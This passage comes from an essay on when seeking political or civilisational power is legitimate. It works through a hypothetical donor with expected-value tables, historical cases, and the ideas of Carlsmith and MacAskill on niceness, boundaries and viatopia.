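| Success depends on being right | To some extent | Weakly | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |
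| Empowers others | Yes, if it informs them | Partly | No | No |
| Reversibility | High | At the next election | Low | Low |
| Accountability | To critics | To voters and courts | Only if discovered | Only if rivals survive |

The third feature matters most to someone who may be wrong. Earlier, the donor gave herself a 30% chance of acting on the correct moral view. Suppose that public argument would win 40% of the time if she is right and 20% if she is wrong, while covertly placing allies would succeed half the time either way. If she argues publicly, she has a 12% chance of winning with the correct view and a 14% chance of winning with a mistaken one. Covertly placing allies raises the first chance by 3 percentage points, to 15%, and the second by 21 points, to 35%.

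Public argument loses this advantage if listeners can't check what they hear, or if one side can buy most of the advertising. But when public argument works well, people who think the donor is mistaken have less reason to fear it, because they expect her to lose the argument.

Her original plan to help allies win office does fairly well on these tests. Her opponents have agreed to the rules, know what she is doing and can win next time. But she is still taking a larger share for her own side, and the two sides may cancel out much of each other's spending. The plan is acceptable because its method is fair, but it isn't necessarily a good use of ten million dollars.

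The problem with covert placement is that it would fail if it were announced. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can succeed only in secret. Militant, a Trotskyist group in Britain's Labour Party, failed this test. Its members claimed only to support a newspaper, but they ran a separate organisation inside the party. By 1983 they had two members of Parliament and great influence over Liverpool's city council. Labour expelled the group's leaders and spent years trying to identify its other members.

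Secrecy isn't always wrong. People who hid fugitive slaves had to lie to slave catchers, but the lies gave them no lasting power over anyone. Someone who secretly fills a ministry with her allies gains power over the people she deceives.

Emergencies are harder to judge, because the danger may be real and there may be no time to consult anyone. In June 1975, shortly after a court found India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, guilty of electoral malpractice, her government declared an emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. She called an election in 1977 and lost. The German decree that suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire of 1933 stayed in force until 1945. India recovered its democracy sooner largely because Gandhi chose to hold a vote, so its recovery is weak evidence that emergency rule is reversible. An emergency power is safer if someone other than its holder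 decides when the emergency begins and ends.

### Niceness and boundaries

A donor who is certain of her values may see all these features as obstacles. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith offers her a moral reason to respect them. Clippy is an imagined AI that wants only to make paperclips and would kill everyone to use their atoms. Carlsmith points out that a sufficiently powerful utilitarian would in theory do the same, because human bodies are an inefficient way of turning matter into pleasure. A rule against killing may not prevent this if it gives way when the stakes are high enough, since the value of billions of galaxies can exceed almost any threshold.

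He thinks decent people differ from Clippy in more than how they want matter to be used. They are also *nice*, meaning they give some weight to what others want simply because others want it. And they respect boundaries, such as those around other people's bodies, homes and property, even when they think what others do within them is pointless. Liberal societies use such boundaries to let people with different values live together.

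To separate these norms from the question of who controls the future, Carlsmith imagines a group of people who love paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, and they fill their own garages with boxes of paperclips. A liberal has no more reason to interfere with them than with stamp collectors. But the group is unusually productive, and over several decades it honestly acquires more power than everyone else combined. It will always respect other people's rights and leave them plenty of room, but it will turn most of the galaxies into paperclips.

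Carlsmith would consider that a catastrophic waste. But he thinks that competing with this group for unclaimed galaxies is very different from defending oneself against a murderer, and that attacking the group to get the galaxies would be different again. The competition resembles a race between two countries to settle uninhabited land. If people treat every difference in values as grounds for violence, they will get either constant violence or a society in which everyone has to want the same things. On this view, the donor may buy land, have children, trade and argue to gain more influence over distant galaxies, but she may not overthrow a government to get it.

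These norms don't require her to tolerate everything. Carlsmith thinks people shouldn't be allowed to torture children in their own homes, or digital minds on their own computers, because those victims have boundaries too. He admits that these judgements rely on particular human values and that the details are difficult. It is unclear, for example, whether wild animals have rights to their territory.

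Liberal norms may also depend on a balance of force. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The technology of liberalism* argues that the most important factor is how widely the ability to attack is spread, and traces democracy to the time when a peasant could easily learn to kill a knight with a gun. If one group could defeat everyone else, it would lose its practical reasons for being nice. Carlsmith says that liberalism needs hard power to defend itself, and that even a society that respects everyone's rights could lose all love, joy and beauty if nobody who cared about them had any power.

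### Distrust without end

A person who concludes that good values need power might then try to deny power to everyone with different values. Carlsmith discusses this danger in a related essay, *An even deeper atheism*. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, meaning that if something very powerful reshaped the world according to slightly wrong values, almost nothing good would be left. He uses this to explain the danger of an AI with the wrong goals. But human values differ too, so the donor could fear almost any other person with that much power for the same reason. She might even fear her future self, who could read a book or fall in love and come to want something slightly different, and so end up trusting only her present self.

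Yudkowsky doesn't go that far. Carlsmith doesn't settle how fragile value is, but he suggests that much of the apparent danger comes from imagining a single agent with unlimited control. People have never had identical values, and they can live together partly because checks and balances mean they don't have to find out what each would do as a dictator. He concludes that people need enough power to protect what is good, but don't need to rule.

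One reader of that essay objected to the idea that sharing the world with powerful beings who have different values is always bad for us. By that reasoning, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, because every new person reduces our share of power. But the reader doubts that anyone would be better off, even selfishly, in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. This argument is persuasive about ordinary life, where people benefit from each other's work, but less persuasive about distant galaxies, because their number doesn't grow with the population. A donor with linear values could therefore welcome more neighbours and still worry about who will control those galaxies.

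### If a worse actor would win

Lizka (2025), in *Notes on dynamism, power, & virtue*, has moved towards favouring restraint in seeking power, partly because she has seen people seek influence for altruistic reasons and then not use it as they had said they would. Often they did not seem to use it at all. She also describes feeling the force of the opposing argument, that restraint seems irresponsible if someone worse will take the power that a better person refuses. On this argument, some decision-makers are dangerously irresponsible, and people who give up power to keep their hands clean are still responsible for what follows.

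Whether the donor should compete depends on what else could happen. Suppose she values a future in which many groups share power at 60, one in which her own side rules alone at 40, and one in which a worse actor rules at 0.

| What she does | Her side rules | Worse actor rules | Power stays shared | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20% | 80% | 48 |
| Competes for control | 30% | 10% | 60% | 48 |
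| Helps prevent anyone from taking control | 0% | 15% | 85% | 51 |

Competing halves the chance of the worst outcome, but she gains nothing overall because it also makes shared power less likely. Prevention reduces the worse actor's chances by only half as much, but it is still better, and it has more potential supporters, including rivals who fear her as much as they fear him.

Prevention can include safeguards that bind the people who create them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, quotes a document in which Anthropic tells its AI system, Claude, to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". Such a rule protects outsiders from worse actors inside the company as well as elsewhere, though the company could later change it.

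Another option is to gain power jointly with partners who can restrain each other. In his interview with Wiblin, MacAskill said he would worry more about the United States building superintelligence alone than about a coalition of democracies doing it together. If each of five countries had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would do so is about 0.03%. All five would also want their AI systems to refuse to help any member's leader stage a coup. The true risk is higher, because the same crisis or technology could undermine all five democracies at once. A single project might also have to stop its competitors to stay ahead, which would itself concentrate power. MacAskill acknowledges a "huge tension" here.

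These alternatives fail when nobody can keep power shared. If the worse actor is otherwise 90% likely to win, doing nothing is worth only 6 to the donor. If competing would give each of them a 45% chance of ruling, it would be worth 24 to her. The argument for taking control is then strong, and the better reply is that she should doubt whether she is really in that situation. Her rival can make the same calculation with the names reversed. MacAskill also suggests, in the Forethought essay, that evolution may have made people sincerely believe they would use power well, because those who believe it are better at getting power.

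Power sought to counter a real danger can outlast that danger. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had abandoned its attempt. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan the following year. Some of those who stayed had other reasons to continue, such as ending the war sooner, but the original reason no longer applied. Someone who seeks power only to stop a worse actor should therefore decide in advance what evidence would show that the threat has ended, and let others judge whether it has.

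### Those left out of the agreement

Animals and future people can't take part in any agreement, so their advocates may have to reduce other people's power to protect them. Animals and future people also can't consent to this, or correct advocates who misunderstand what they want. The British abolitionists had a similar role, but enslaved and formerly enslaved people could speak for themselves. For example, Olaudah Equiano's account of his life, published in 1789, helped to change British opinion.

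Advocates can still use methods that their human opponents accept. In 2018, about 63% of California voters supported a law banning the sale of pork, veal and eggs from animals kept in very small spaces. Farmers could campaign against the law and later challenge it in court. So a campaign for beings who can't bargain doesn't have to be secret or irreversible.

But fair methods don't guarantee animals a fair result. In 2022, about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming. The animals had no vote in either place. If their suffering matters as much as their advocates believe, the Swiss result allowed an enormous harm to continue, even though it would pass every procedural test of legitimacy. The donor could reply that this justifies covert action or force, but nobody can confirm that she speaks for the animals. Deep ecologists and animal welfarists both claim to act for wild animals,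 and at most one side can be right about which future is better for them.

Unlike animals, future people will eventually be able to decide for themselves, if the present generation leaves them the power to do so. Carlsmith notes that even a democratic process involving everyone alive would include only a tiny fraction of the people its decisions might affect. Lizka therefore thinks a central task is to hand power responsibly to the next generation of decision-makers, and warns against locking future people in by claiming too much power now. Handing over power gives future people a share of control without anyone having to guess their values. But it doesn't protect people who will never exist because of a decision made today, or digital minds whose creators have trained them to want whatever suits the creators.

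### Power on behalf of everyone

Someone could also seek power without intending to favour her own values. She might promise to serve a compromise among all value systems, such as the weighted sum that Oesterheld proposed. *Considerations for growing the pie* estimates how much this would weaken each of its five arguments against seeking power, though its author holds the view only weakly:

| Argument against seeking power | How much of it the compromise removes |
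|---|---|
| Groups with different values all do better if they all enlarge the pie | All |
| Other people's considered values matter in themselves | Most |
| The power-seeker may be wrong or misuse power | Some |
| Other people will resist | Little |
| The stakes are higher in worlds where people converge | None |

The post doesn't explain these estimates, but most of them make sense. A person who serves everyone's values no longer takes a larger share for her own, which removes the first argument. She will also give weight to what others want. She is less likely to impose a personal moral error, but she could still misjudge the compromise or abandon it. Her opponents would still have only her word that she serves everyone's values. If people would come to agree after reflection, they need the time and safety to do so more than they need a ruler who has calculated a compromise for them.

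She also has to decide whose values to include. Carlsmith considers Yudkowsky's proposal of *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which a very capable AI does what existing humans would want if they were better informed and wiser, to the extent that they would want the same things. Yudkowsky includes all humans, not just the AI's programmers, partly for fairness. Carlsmith asks why the same reasons would not also apply to AI systems that have moral status. If those systems can be excluded because their values are different, the programmers could exclude many humans for the same reason, and eventually everyone but themselves. But if she tries to include everyone, she has to give some weight to sadists' values or find a principled reason to leave them out.

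The person seeking power might hope to settle these questions once she has it, with the help of a wise AI. Carlsmith compares this to asking a genie what to do while your mother is drowning. The genie may truthfully answer that you should have saved her, but by then she is dead. Similarly, someone who takes over the world to find out what everyone would want may learn that people didn't want anyone to take it over, and giving the power back would not undo the wrong.

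She could avoid this by asking for consent first. If many groups helped to write the compromise, could inspect how she applied it, and could dismiss her, they would have much less reason to resist. But she would then be a public official with limited powers, and would no longer need to seize control.

### Viatopia

Groups that can't agree on a compromise among their values may still agree on what kind of society should make the later decisions. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for one such society, viatopia, which can guide itself towards a near-best future. He presents it as an intermediate stage, and the name means "by way of this place". He compares it to a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life.

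MacAskill contrasts this aim with those of utopians and protopians. Utopians design an ideal society and try to build it, but past utopias often look appalling to later generations, and he expects the same of any designed today. Protopians solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this approach gives too little guidance if superintelligence brings many huge problems at once, because people would have to choose, for example, between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down so that they have time to become wiser and safer.

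Rawls used the term *primary goods* for the liberties, income and other things that people need whatever their aims. Forethought suggests that a society might have primary goods of its own. MacAskill's provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low risks of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and to avoid war. To help a society choose well, he would also keep many futures possible and organise debate so that better arguments win over time. He and Toby Ord have promoted one proposal for such a society, the *long reflection*, in which humanity first makes itself safe and then takes its time to work out what a flourishing society would be.

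Most of this creates more value by nearly everyone's standards. The donor and her opponents could both support it, and her pandemic prevention already contributes to one item on the list. She also has a reason to limit her own side's power, because a society where only her allies could decide would have fewer futures open to it.

Some people would still lose. A group that expects to win control would soon have to give up that chance, and anyone who wants to make a doctrine permanent would have to leave it open to challenge. The items on the list can also conflict. Technology that brings abundance may make it easier to seize power, and a long reflection may delay cures for people who are ill now. Viatopia doesn't specify how much present people should sacrifice to keep better futures possible, so people will still have to settle that through ordinary politics.

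The most difficult condition is stability. MacAskill wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn, but people also need to be able to correct any mistakes in them. Germany's 1949 constitution combines these aims by letting two-thirds majorities in both chambers of parliament change most of it, while forbidding any majority to remove the principles of democracy or human dignity. A viatopia would need something similar for the whole world, and its founders would have to choose the few rules that nobody could change. They would have more influence over the future than almost anyone after them, so the tests of consent, honesty and accountability apply to them too. A small group that seized power to create a viatopia would remove the competing views and open debate meant to guide it.
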